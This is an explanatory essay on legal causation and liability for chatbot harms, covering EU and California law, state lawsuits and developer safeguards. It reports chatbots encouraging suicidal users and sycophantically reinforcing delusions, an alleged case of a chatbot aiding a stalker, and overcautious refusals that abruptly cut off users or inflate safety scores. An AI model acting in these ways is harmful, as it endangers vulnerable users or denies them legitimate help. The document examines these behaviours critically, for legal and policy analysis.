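The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* for damages required jurors to give each party a "percentage of responsibility for K.G.M.'s harm". Meta's 70% is its share of the responsibility divided among those parties, not the share of her depression that came from Instagram. If Instagram had caused 70% of her depression and YouTube the other 30%, the abuse and the family conflict would have contributed nothing, and the jurors never had to decide whether that was true.

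The percentages partly reflect causation, since jurors could assign one to a company only after finding that it had caused harm. But the American Law Institute also advises jurors to consider how risky each party's conduct was and what the party knew, as well as how strongly the conduct was connected to the harm. Because a percentage combines these judgments, nobody can recover the causal part from it. A reckless company whose product made a small difference could get the same percentage as a slightly careless one whose product made a large difference.

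Carro and Lagnado's participants did not have to make their ratings total 100, but the ratings still did not measure how much difference each party made. When Brown had ordered the hacking, participants thought the loss would have been much more likely without him (59 out of 100) than without the developer's contribution (29). By that standard the developer made the larger difference, yet they rated Brown as at least as much of a cause, probably because he had meant to rob the bank. Percentages that must total 100 also depend on who is on the list. If a court adds a careless therapist to the verdict form, the developer's percentage will probably fall, even though the chatbot's effect on the patient has not changed.

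The sum of money that jurors divide is a better guide to the causal judgment. In Tom's case, that sum is the $60,000 that the faulty chatbot added to the cost of his illness. If jurors then cut the developer's share to 60% because Tom was already ill, he would get $36,000, and they would have counted his illness twice. They could properly reduce his award for his own carelessness, such as ignoring his doctor's advice while he was well. To prevent the double counting, a judge could tell jurors that being ill is not a fault and have them write down what the illness would have cost anyway before they assign percentages.

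## Laws and lawsuits that require less proof of causation

A claimant has to prove that the chatbot contributed to the harm before jurors can divide an award, and few families can show what a user would have done without it. Legislatures can make causation easier to prove by telling courts to presume that a defect caused the harm. They can also penalise a developer's conduct whether or not it hurt anyone, or let officials seek court orders that require changes but don't compensate the victims.

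### The EU's presumption of causation

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) requires member states to make companies liable for harm from defective products even if the companies were not careless. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that first reach the EU market from that date. Because directives bind governments and not private companies, claimants in a country that misses the deadline will generally have to rely on existing national law, which judges must read in line with the directive as far as they can.

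The directive counts software as a product, even when a company supplies it free, so European families should mostly not face the Californian dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. They can claim for death and for "medically recognised damage to psychological health", which would include a psychotic episode but probably not loneliness or a dependence on the chatbot that no doctor would diagnose.

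Under Article 10, the claimant must ordinarily prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but courts must presume one or more of these in some situations. They must presume a defect if the company fails to hand over relevant evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage.

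A claimant can obtain a presumption of causation in either of two ways:

- The claimant establishes that the product was defective, and the damage is of a kind "typically consistent with the defect".
- Proving causation is excessively difficult even after the company has disclosed its evidence, for example because the science is complex, and the claimant shows that a causal link is likely.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. Suppose that Leo, the invented user whose chatbot encouraged him to attempt suicide, lived in France. If he proved that the chatbot was defective because it encouraged suicidal users, the court would presume that the defect caused his attempt, since a suicide attempt is the kind of harm to expect from that defect. The developer would then have to show that Leo would have opened the forum and made the attempt anyway. If the evidence fitted both explanations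 equally well, Leo should win, whereas in California the judge would have to direct a verdict for the developer.

The second way helps claimants in some EU countries, such as Germany, where courts normally expect them to convince the judge of a fact, which is harder than showing that it is likely. American lawyers may not see what it adds, since their clients only ever have to show that causation is more likely than not.

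In 2017 the EU's top court had already held that national courts could infer from serious, specific and consistent evidence that a vaccine had caused an illness, even without scientific consensus, according to Mondaq's *Defective by design*. The patient in that case had developed multiple sclerosis soon after a vaccination and had no family history of it. A chatbot user with a long psychiatric history could not offer similar evidence. Article 10 helps him more, because once he has established a defect and a harm typical of that defect, his illness matters only if the developer uses it to rebut the presumption.

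Claimants with a plausible case can also ask the court to make the company disclose evidence, which could include chat logs and internal safety tests. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* describes this as a way to help injured people prove their claims. But the company can also get evidence from the claimant if it shows a need for it, so families may have to hand over a therapist's notes. Courts must limit both kinds of disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate.

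If someone else's conduct contributed to the damage, the company's liability stays the same. A developer could not pay Leo less because a therapist had been careless or a forum had also encouraged him. But under Article 13, his own fault can reduce the company's liability or remove it entirely. If a court blamed a user for a suicide, the family could receive nothing. The directive does not define fault, so national courts will have to decide whether a suicidal or delusional person can be at fault.

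### California's SB 243

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, directly regulates the conduct of companies that offer "companion chatbots". It defines these as systems that give human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Bots used only for purposes such as customer service are exempt. The definition may cover ChatGPT as well as apps such as Replika.

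A company may not let such a chatbot talk to users unless it maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the company must publish details of it. From July 2027, companies must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on their protocols and how many referrals they made. These reports don't have to include how many people used the chatbot or what happened to them afterwards, so they can't be used to calculate a rate of harm.

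Anyone who suffers "injury in fact as a result of a violation" can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. An "injury in fact" is a real and concrete harm, which may be small. Claimants still have to prove that the violation caused them some injury, but they can recover the $1,000 minimum per violation without proving how large the injury was.

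In an invented example, Nora tells a companion chatbot with no suicide protocol that she wants to die. It continues a role-play, and she has a severe panic attack. A week later she attempts suicide and is left with $40,000 in hospital bills. If she proves that the missing protocol caused the panic attack, she can recover at least $1,000. To recover the $40,000, she has to prove that she would not have attempted suicide if the chatbot had followed a proper protocol. That could be difficult if the protocol would only have given her a crisis number, because she might not have called it.

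The law requires developers to maintain a protocol, so a developer that has a reasonable one could argue that a single bad reply is not a violation. Courts will also have to decide whether a developer without a protocol commits one violation or a new one in every conversation. At $1,000 per violation, their answer could greatly change how much the developer owes in a suit on behalf of many users.

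New York's S-3008C is the other early law on companion chatbots named in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. It also requires a protocol for suicidal users, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it, whereas California's SB 243 drew attention because it lets injured people sue. CalMatters (2025) reported that some child-safety advocates still thought SB 243 too weak and turned against it, while a technology trade group that had opposed the bill came to accept it after changes to the text.

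### Adam's Law

California strengthened its rules on 10 September 2026 with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. OpenAI supported the law, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). SB 1119 replaces SB 243's special rules for minors but leaves SB 243's suicide protocol in place for users of all ages.

Most of the new duties start in July 2027, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). Companies that allow children to use their chatbots must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbots from encouraging self-harm, flattering a child excessively or discouraging a child from telling an adult about a health concern. If a company finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to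 a crisis helpline.

Under Adam's Law, a public prosecutor can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one, without proving that any child was harmed. A child can sue only for "actual harm" that resulted from a violation, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress. The law has no equivalent of SB 243's $1,000 minimum, so a family suing under it has to prove both causation and the size of the loss.

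Earlier drafts of the bill would have imposed a general duty to ensure that a chatbot did not pose an unreasonable risk of harm to minors, and would have let families seek punitive damages. Legislators removed both provisions, according to the bill's history on CalMatters (2026).

The final law may still help families with evidence. If a company learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, it must keep the records that indicate self-harm, or a risk of it, for at least three years.

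### Blaming the AI

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), also in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. For example, a developer cannot defend itself by saying that nobody programmed the chatbot to encourage a suicide and that it came up with the words by itself.

In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), the office of Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, linked it to cases in which AI had "coaxed children into self-harm or even suicide". The law may have little effect on those cases because it lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. OpenAI can still argue that a user was already ill, would have found the same material elsewhere or was partly to blame. The law firm Baker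 Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

AB 316 also doesn't specify where jurors should place the blame they would have put on the AI. Participants in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues often shifted some of it to the victim or the user. A developer could encourage jurors to do the same by presenting evidence of the user's fault, which the law allows.

### The states' suits over safety claims

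On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states, including Arizona, Iowa and West Virginia, sued OpenAI. They mainly alleged that it had made unfounded claims about safety, particularly to parents. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the complaints cite OpenAI's age rating of 12+ or 13+ for its app and an allegedly broken promise to devote more of its computing power to safety research. The states filed separately in their own courts, but they share lawyers, and long passages of their complaints are the same.

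Consumer-protection laws differ, but a state generally has to prove that a company's statements were likely to mislead people. It does not have to prove that a particular person believed them and was harmed. The suits mention suicides and delusions as examples of why the alleged safety claims were untrue. OpenAI could not defeat such a suit by showing that one of those users would have died anyway. The arguments that suicide was the user's own act, or that the user was at fault, are also largely irrelevant.

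A family suing over a misleading statement has to prove much more. If parents say they let their son use ChatGPT because of its age rating, they have to show that they would have refused if OpenAI had described the risks honestly, and that he would then have lived. Even if they had refused, he might have used it at a friend's house or switched to another chatbot.

The states still have to address causation in some claims. OpenAI's promise about computing power could be false even if ChatGPT never hurt anyone, but a claim that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers is false only if ChatGPT endangers them. To prove that it does, a state needs some evidence of general causation, such as tests in which the chatbot encourages self-harm. The state does not have to show how many teenagers were harmed or which ones.

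States in such cases usually seek penalties and court orders, which don't necessarily compensate families. In August 2026, Meta settled similar claims by state attorneys general about its social media apps. Legal observers cited in the California Courts Newsroom's *Meta settlement leaves thousands of youth-harm cases unresolved* (2026) say the settlement will not bind individual plaintiffs, so those plaintiffs still have to prove causation themselves.

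A court order can prevent future harm without anyone identifying past victims. In the hypothetical group of 100,000 vulnerable users, a safer chatbot would prevent 50 cases, which is a good reason to order the repair even though nobody knows which users those would be. But if the court finds that the company made a misleading statement, the simplest remedy is to stop making it. The company could then correct its advertising without changing the chatbot, unless the court also ordered changes to the product.

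### School districts that sued over their costs

Four school districts, in California, Florida, Washington and Rhode Island, sued Meta, Google, Snapchat and TikTok to recover the costs of dealing with students' mental health and behaviour. If courts had accepted this approach, a district might have used statistics to estimate how much social media had added to its costs, without proving which students' depression it had caused.

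In November 2026, a California appeal court refused to revive the school districts' claims for negligence and public nuisance (conduct that harms the community at large), according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. The court agreed with a 2024 decision by Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who later presided over the K.G.M. trial. Kuhl reasoned that the districts do not experience addiction themselves and that students' addiction does not physically injure the districts, according to Insurance Journal (2024). On this reasoning, the districts would lose even with perfect statistical evidence, because the students suffered the harm. A Californian district that sued a chatbot developer would probably face the same objection.

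Other courts may be more receptive. In 2026, the US District Court for the Northern District of California let a Kentucky school district's negligence and nuisance claims against the social media companies go to trial. Meta settled that case in May, but claims by about 1,200 other districts remain, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Sidesteps School Social Media Lawsuit* (2026). The California ruling also does not bind the courts hearing the eight states' suits against OpenAI, which involve other kinds of claims.

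Statistics would have been hard to produce anyway. *Court Dismisses School Districts’ Lawsuits Over Social Media “Addiction”* (2024), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, objected that students' difficulties come from many overlapping social problems. To estimate how much social media had added to those difficulties, a district would have needed a baseline that accounted for all of these problems.

### Paying too much or too little

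Supporters of these laws can point out that developers hold most of the evidence. A family may have the chat log, but the company knows how it tested the model and how often the same fault appeared in other conversations. Under ordinary rules, missing evidence usually hurts the claimant, even when the company could have collected it. A presumption of causation gives the company a reason to investigate, because the company loses if it cannot explain what happened.

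They can also argue that a developer may otherwise pay nothing for harm that it certainly caused. Under a strict doubling rule, all 150 people who harmed themselves in the invented cohort would lose their cases, including at least 50 who would not have harmed themselves if they had used the safer version.

A presumption of causation could produce the opposite error. If the developer could not rebut it in any of the cases, it would have to compensate all 150 people, although as many as 100 of them would have harmed themselves anyway. This objection is much stronger for suicide than for most harms from defective products. When a phone battery explodes and its owner has burns, the burns rarely have another plausible cause. A suicide attempt may be a typical result of a chatbot encouraging suicide, but it is also a typical result of severe depression. The right to rebut the presumption helps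 the developer only if there is good evidence of what the user would have done without the chatbot, and the presumption exists because such evidence is scarce.

A penalty for conduct can avoid both errors, at least in theory. Suppose each of the 50 extra cases costs $1 million, so the fault does $50 million of harm. A penalty of $500 for each of the 100,000 users would also total $50 million, and nobody would have to decide whose attempt the chatbot caused. But to set the right penalty, officials would need to know the total harm from the fault, which no study has yet measured for a real chatbot. Adam's Law instead sets maximum amounts per child. If all 100,000 users were children and a negligent violation affected all of them, the limit would be $500 million, ten times the harm. The limit would be the same if the violation had hurt nobody, although a court could impose less.

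Critics also worry that strict rules could deprive people of useful services. Governor Gavin Newsom made this argument in 2025 when he vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill on children's chatbots. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, he wanted protections that did not "effectively ban the use of the technology altogether". Even under Adam's Law, a company can avoid most of the duties by excluding children. Children who had found a chatbot helpful would then lose it, and some might turn to a less careful one.

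This is a good argument against penalising every failure without considering whom the chatbot helps. It is weaker against a rule aimed at a specific fault, such as encouraging a suicidal user, because a developer can correct the fault and keep the service. Such a rule is also easier to defend than a presumption of causation, because it doesn't require a court to attribute a death to the chatbot when the evidence is evenly balanced. But penalties under Adam's Law go to the prosecutor's office or a state enforcement fund, so a bereaved family seeking compensation still has to prove that the chatbot made a difference.

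## What each approach would require of developers

Unlike courts and prosecutors, who deal with harm that has already happened, developers have to decide in advance how their chatbot will reply to someone who mentions suicide, usually without knowing how ill that person is. The main approaches to causation would lead them to different decisions. The counterfactual approach would require developers to compare their chatbot with whatever users would otherwise turn to. The proximate-cause approach would require them to act on dangers they could foresee, and the attributable-fraction approach would require them to measure how many people came to harm. The table applies these approaches to five design choices.

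| Design choice | Counterfactual | Proximate cause | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions about suicide | Withhold what users could not easily find elsewhere | Withhold dangerous details from anyone who has shown signs of distress | Compare rates of self-harm under stricter and looser rules |
| Delusions | Agree no more readily than a safer version would | Stop agreeing and suggest outside help once signs of psychosis or mania appear | Compare how many users of each version need treatment for psychosis |
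| Long sessions and memory | Test with long histories and with memory on, and fix whatever gets worse | Suggest breaks, and carry warning signs over to later conversations | Compare sleep and relapses with and without memory |
| Crisis referral | Check that referring users helps more than other replies would | Refer at the first clear sign of danger | Count how many users reach help and how many later attempt suicide |
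| Alerts to other people | Check that alerts reveal dangers nobody else would have noticed | Alert someone when the danger looks serious and close | Compare users with and without alerts |

### Comparing a chatbot with its alternatives

The counterfactual approach would require a developer to find and fix the features that add harm. The developer could run the same conversations through its own chatbot, a version without the suspect feature, and its rivals' chatbots. It could also compare its chatbot's factual answers with search results.

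Weilnhammer and colleagues' audit of nine chatbots is a good model for the comparison with rivals. The scores of some chatbots, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, depended heavily on who the simulated user was and what he wanted. A chatbot could therefore have a good average score and still be worse than its rivals for people with mania. The researchers used Petri, a free testing tool from Anthropic, so other developers can make similar comparisons. Anthropic reports that in November 2025 its 4.5 models were less sycophantic on Petri than any other leading model it tested.

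Such comparisons would probably lead a developer to work mainly on delusions and long sessions, because a search engine does not remember users or talk to them all night. The comparisons would give the developer much less reason to withhold facts. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot's factual answers reach 20 people who then attempt suicide, and that 19 of them would have found the same facts within minutes. On this comparison, the developer has reason to prevent only one of the 20 attempts. If its rivals reason this way too, none of them has much reason to withhold the facts, so they stay easy to find.

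Using a safer version of the chatbot as the baseline does not solve this problem, since a user could still search after that version refused. The developer should at least test how long the search would take, because a suicidal impulse may pass during even a short delay.

### Acting on signs of danger

The proximate-cause approach gives a developer a reason to withhold even facts that any search engine supplies. If a user has just written that he wants to die, the developer can foresee the danger of answering his next question, but cannot know whether he would have searched for the answer instead. The same question from a student writing an essay carries much less risk. A chatbot therefore has to interpret each message in the context of earlier ones. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes changes with this aim.

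Olisaeloka and colleagues argue that a user's vulnerability and pattern of use, and the way a company has tuned its chatbot, can together create "foreseeable risk conditions". They want developers to detect unusually intensive use, prompt people to take breaks and sleep, and connect them quickly with human help in a crisis. Age checks follow from the same reasoning, because a developer can foresee that children will use a popular chatbot and that some of them will be in distress.

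A developer that knows of a weakness may also have to warn people about it. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which acknowledged that ChatGPT might give a crisis number when someone first mentioned suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. In a failure-to-warn claim over a later death, a jury could ask whether OpenAI had told users and parents about this as plainly as it told readers of its website.

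Alerts are probably the hardest of these duties to carry out well. In the earlier invented example, 10,000 users a week tell a chatbot that they want to die, and 20 of them attempt suicide within days. If the company sent an alert about every one of them, 9,980 alerts would be about people who would not have attempted suicide in that time anyway. Suppose reviewers could narrow the group to 200 people who included 10 of the 20. They would still send 190 alerts about people who were not going to attempt suicide that week, and would miss half of those who were. Some of the 190 might welcome a call from a friend, but others might stop confiding in anyone or be afraid of the person who received the alert.

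### When looking for danger creates liability

A developer that detects danger also creates evidence that it knew about the danger. In April 2026, an anonymous woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him write false psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family and clients. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026), she alleges that OpenAI deactivated his account after flagging it for activity related to mass-casualty weapons, and that a human safety team reviewed the account the next day and restored it. She also says OpenAI called her own report about him "extremely serious and troubling" but took no further action. OpenAI said it was reviewing her complaint and had suspended the relevant accounts. If her allegations are true, the flag and the review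 are strong evidence of what the company knew, and she would have had a weaker case if it had never checked his account.

Ramakrishnan warns that lawsuits can discourage investigation. A company can use a record of careful investigation to show that it took reasonable care, but claimants can use the same record to prove causation, or to show that the company knew of the danger and should pay punitive damages. This incentive also affects what a company stores. Ramakrishnan points out that victims will find it harder to trace a harm to a model that anyone can download than to one that runs on a company's servers, which can keep logs. A chatbot company that quickly deleted conversations would gain a similar advantage, although it might have a good reason to delete them, since many users would not want it to keep what they wrote at their worst moments.

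However, a company that deliberately avoids learning about a danger can be negligent for that reason alone. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), which Ramakrishnan cites, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court wrote that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows or should know is too harmful for anyone to use. By the same reasoning, a company with hundreds of millions of users should find out how its chatbot responds to users who are suicidal.

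Courts can also discourage developers from leaving chatbots untested by giving claimants the benefit of the doubt about causation. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and such an accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. Ramakrishnan thinks judges may need something like this rule when a child with an existing mental illness dies by suicide after using a chatbot and the evidence of causation is unclear. A developer that had never tested its chatbot on conversations with such children would struggle to show that it took care, and would also lose much of the advantage it usually gets from uncertainty about causation. But the rule helps only claimants who can prove negligence, and they may have to pay for their own tests if the developer did none.

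Developers also need test results to defend themselves, because they argue that they took reasonable precautions. In its answer to the Raines, for example, OpenAI said that GPT-4o had passed tests concerning users' mental health. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer had argued that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's dangerous behaviour.

### Measuring what happens to users

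Under the attributable-fraction approach, a developer would have to find out what happens to its users after they close the app. It would keep a comparison group whenever it made an important change, and publish the number of people harmed along with the number who used each version. Olisaeloka and colleagues similarly recommend monitoring after release and reports of adverse events. Morrin and colleagues suggest supervised experiments with different levels of sycophancy and different ways of ending a risky conversation. They also suggest checking whether people referred to support engaged with it.

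OpenAI has done part of this. Its documentation for GPT-5.1 distinguishes measurements of live conversations from tests on very long conversations chosen to be close to the worst case. Only the live measurements can show how common a problem is, because testing the hardest cases doesn't show how often they occur. But the live measurements don't include whether anyone later attempts suicide.

Outcomes also take a long time to measure. To detect the faulty version's 50 extra cases in the invented cohort, a study would have to follow very large groups for a year. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, with several models in between, so it might replace a version before a study of that version was finished. The approach is better suited to features that last through many versions, such as memory and alerts.

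### What the developer would pay for the 150 cases

How much care a developer takes will depend partly on how much the harm costs it. In the invented cohort of 100,000 vulnerable users, there are 150 cases of serious self-harm in a year, against 120 with forums, videos or search and 100 with a safer version of the chatbot. Suppose that each case costs $1 million and that everyone who is harmed makes a claim. A repair that turns the faulty version into the safer one prevents 50 cases, so it is worth making if it costs less than $50 million a year. The developer, however, will compare the cost with what it would save in damages:

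| Liability rule (all figures invented) | Damages without the repair | Damages with the repair | Saving from the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling rule | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Proportional, compared with forums, videos or search | $30 million | $0 | $30 million |
| Proportional, compared with the safer version | $50 million | $0 | $50 million |
| Full liability, but only if the developer was careless | $150 million | $0 | $150 million |
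| Full liability for every case | $150 million | $100 million | $50 million |

Suppose the repair costs $40 million. The chatbot does not double the risk on either baseline, so under a strict doubling rule the developer pays for none of the 150 cases and has no financial reason to make the repair.

Under proportional liability, a claimant receives damages in proportion to the probability that the chatbot caused the harm. If the baseline is the safer version, that probability is 50/150, so each of the 150 people receives a third of $1 million. The developer pays $50 million in total, so it saves money by making the $40 million repair. If the baseline is forums, videos or search, each person receives only a fifth of $1 million, and the developer pays $30 million. The repair would cost more than that, so the developer would not make it, and the 50 preventable cases would continue every year.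 Proportional liability therefore gives the right incentive only if the baseline is the safer version that the developer could have supplied.

*Uncertainty Over Causation and the Determination of Civil Liability* (Shavell, 1985) reached a similar conclusion with a general model of accidents. If courts require a probability of causation above some threshold, such as 50%, some parties may pay too little and take less care. In the model, liability in proportion to the probability of causation was better than every other rule and produced ideal behaviour. According to Stremitzer and Tabbach, proportional liability makes a careless party bear exactly the consequences of falling below the standard of care.

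Full liability that applies only when the developer was careless gives it too strong an incentive to take care. The repair would save the developer $150 million, three times the value of the harm prevented, so it might pay for precautions that cost far more than they are worth. This would not happen if courts always knew which precautions were reasonable, because the developer could take those and stop. But jurors who know that a user died may believe that a careful company would have done more. *Negligence-Based Proportional Liability* warns that courts encourage defensive practice when they resolve doubts about causation in claimants' favour. It argues that more people may even come to harm if courts judge with hindsight or if those responsible cannot afford to pay.

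If the developer must pay for every case however careful it was, it saves $50 million by making the repair, which is the right amount. But it still owes $100 million for cases the repaired chatbot did not cause, which gives it a strong reason to exclude vulnerable users.

These calculations change if few people sue. If only 30 of the 150 sued, the developer would pay $10 million under proportional liability with the safer baseline and $30 million under full liability for carelessness. Both amounts are less than the $40 million cost of the repair, but full liability would be closer to the true harm of $50 million.

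Proportional liability also compensates people inaccurately. The 50 people who would have escaped harm with the safer version get a third of what they lost, and the other 100 also get a third, for harm they would have suffered anyway. This is a serious objection for anyone who thinks damages should put right a wrong done to a particular person. It matters less to someone who mainly wants to prevent future cases, since nobody can identify the 50.

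### Harm prevented and harm caused

The 30 extra cases compared with forums, videos or search are a net figure, which could result from the chatbot harming 80 people in the cohort and protecting 50. A public health official would normally use the net figure, because her aim is to reduce the total. Tort law deals with wrongs to particular people, so a surgeon who has saved 50 lives still has to compensate a patient he carelessly injures. Likewise, each of the 80 people harmed would have a claim if they could prove causation and negligence.

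If courts calculated proportional damages from the net increase, they would bring the public health view into tort law. The developer would pay for only 30 cases, because the 50 people it protected would be counted against 50 of those it harmed. The people it harmed would therefore receive less compensation.

Tort law considers benefits to other people at an earlier stage, when a court decides whether the conduct was careless. Ramakrishnan sees this as an advantage of negligence over strict liability. A developer receives only part of the benefit its product brings to the public, so if it had to pay for all the harm, it might withdraw something useful.

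Whether a benefit should excuse a harm depends on whether both come from the same feature. If a chatbot's referrals save some users and its agreement with delusions harms others, the developer can keep the referrals and correct the agreement, so the referrals should not excuse the harm. Warmth is a harder case because it may comfort lonely people but reinforce delusions in others. The developer would then have to weigh the two effects, unless its chatbot can distinguish between these users. Anthropic tested whether its models could correct course when they took over conversations from older versions that might have been too agreeable. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 37% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 only 10%. The company attributes the results to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy, as it had trained Haiku to push back more, which could feel excessive to users.

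The evidence of benefit is often weak. According to Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025), Anthropic found that people who talked to Claude about emotional issues tended to become more positive during the conversation. They might have cheered up just as much by talking to a friend, and a change within a conversation is poor evidence of how they felt the next day.

### Turning vulnerable users away

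A developer that had to pay for every case could avoid paying anything by closing the accounts of the 100,000 vulnerable users, if it could identify them. Those users would turn to forums, videos or search, and 120 of them would harm themselves, 20 more than with the repaired chatbot. The developer would owe nothing for those cases, but would owe $100 million if it repaired the chatbot and kept these users. Proportional liability with the safer version as the baseline removes the incentive to close accounts, because a developer that has made the repair owes nothing.

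An abrupt refusal can exclude someone from help in a similar way. Morrin and colleagues compare it to a psychotherapist walking out when the conversation gets difficult. Patients whose therapy ends early tend to do worse, and when a crisis call drops unexpectedly, the helper may lose the chance to calm the caller. Morrin and colleagues accept that none of this proves any chatbot rule is harmful. Patients may also leave therapy because they are already getting worse. The evidence still gives developers a reason to test refusals as carefully as other replies.

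To make refusals less abrupt, OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give a partial or general answer when a detailed one could be unsafe. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and also refused fewer harmless ones. A company that reported only how safely its model handled harmful requests could improve its score by making the model refuse every request.

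Anthropic requires users of Claude's own website to be 18 or over, asks them to confirm their age, and disables accounts it finds belong to minors. The American organisation Common Sense Media advises teenagers not to use Claude for emotional support, although it found that Claude offers crisis resources when users show signs of an emergency. OpenAI admits teenagers but gives them a restricted version, which *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes. On the counterfactual approach, the better policy depends on what excluded teenagers do next. Exclusion may protect them if most go without a chatbot and talk to other people, but a restricted version could be safer if they would otherwise move to a less careful chatbot.

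### Claimed improvements in replies

Most of the safeguards the two companies describe fit the proximate-cause approach, because they detect signs of danger and change how the chatbot responds. Both companies compare new models with their older ones, which helps show whether a change reduced bad replies. They have published much less about what happens to users.

In October 2025, OpenAI said that an update to GPT-5 had reduced replies that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80% across several areas of mental health. More than 170 clinicians had helped with the work. For difficult conversations about problems such as psychosis and mania, the size of the improvement depends on the measure:

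- In live conversations, OpenAI estimated that unsatisfactory replies fell by 65% compared with the August version of GPT-5.
- In an automated test, the share of satisfactory replies rose from 27% to 92%, so unsatisfactory ones fell by 89%.
- Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found 39% fewer undesirable replies.

The clinicians found the smallest improvement even though they compared the update with GPT-4o, which OpenAI considered worse than the August version of GPT-5. The conversations differed, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they are still a reason to be cautious about automated scores.

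Nobody can convert these figures directly into lives saved. A 65% reduction in bad replies would prevent about 33 of the 50 extra cases in the invented cohort if harm fell in proportion, but far fewer if most of the harm came from lost sleep and isolation.

In May 2026, OpenAI introduced "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to another for a limited time. They address danger signs scattered across several chats, a problem central to the Florida State University case. OpenAI reported that its updates increased safe replies about suicide and self-harm by 50% in long conversations, and by 39% in tests that covered several conversations. It did not give the starting rates. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60%, which would leave 40% of replies unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, which would leave 10%.

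Anthropic does give such rates. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of extended test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 56% for Opus 4.1. When the models had to continue real conversations that an older version had sometimes handled badly, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 91% of cases and Opus 4.1 in 36%.

Progress has not been steady, however. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse in some respects at discussing suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with the problem by changing the instructions the models receive on claude.ai. It reported mixed safety results again for Mythos 5.1, and again found that these instructions helped. But the instructions do not automatically protect people who use the model through another company's app. This may partly explain why the models Cantor and colleagues tested answered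 risky questions about suicide more readily through developer interfaces than through the companies' own apps.

There is also still no agreed standard for identifying suicidal thoughts or for what counts as an appropriate reply, according to Partnership on AI (2026), an organisation that develops guidance for the industry. So a score of 90% from one company may not mean the same as 90% from another.

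### Alerts to parents and trusted contacts

Under its August 2025 policy, OpenAI sent conversations about harming others to human reviewers, who could contact the police about an imminent threat. It did not refer self-harm cases to the police, to protect users' privacy. It has since added alerts to people close to the user. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can receive alerts in some high-risk situations and set hours when the teenager cannot use ChatGPT.

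OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature for adults. A user nominates another adult, who has a week to accept. If the system later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained reviewers then look at the case, and OpenAI aims to complete this review within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact gets a short message that includes none of the chat. Requiring consent and human review should reduce needless or unwelcome alerts, but an hour may be too long in a crisis, and the feature cannot help someone who never set it up.

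Many people may not know the feature exists. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a producer opened a new account and saw no mention of it. When she asked ChatGPT about it, the reply suggested she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no figures. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, said the company should ideally offer the feature to everyone before an emergency. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist, doubted that a chatbot could persuade people to name a contact if they believed they were a burden to others. Some of the people who most need the feature may therefore be unlikely to use it.

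A developer also needs to act on warnings from outside. Anthropic says it has internal procedures for concerns reported by users or other people, which include assessing how specific and imminent a suicide risk is. Such procedures would be relevant to a case like the anonymous woman's, in which the alleged failure came after warnings from both the company's system and the victim.

Trusted Contact would also suit an experiment. OpenAI does not prompt every user to set up the feature, so it could prompt a random half of a large group and compare how many people in each half later reached a friend or a doctor. If it counted everyone in each half, whether or not they set up a contact, the result would not depend on who chose to use the feature.
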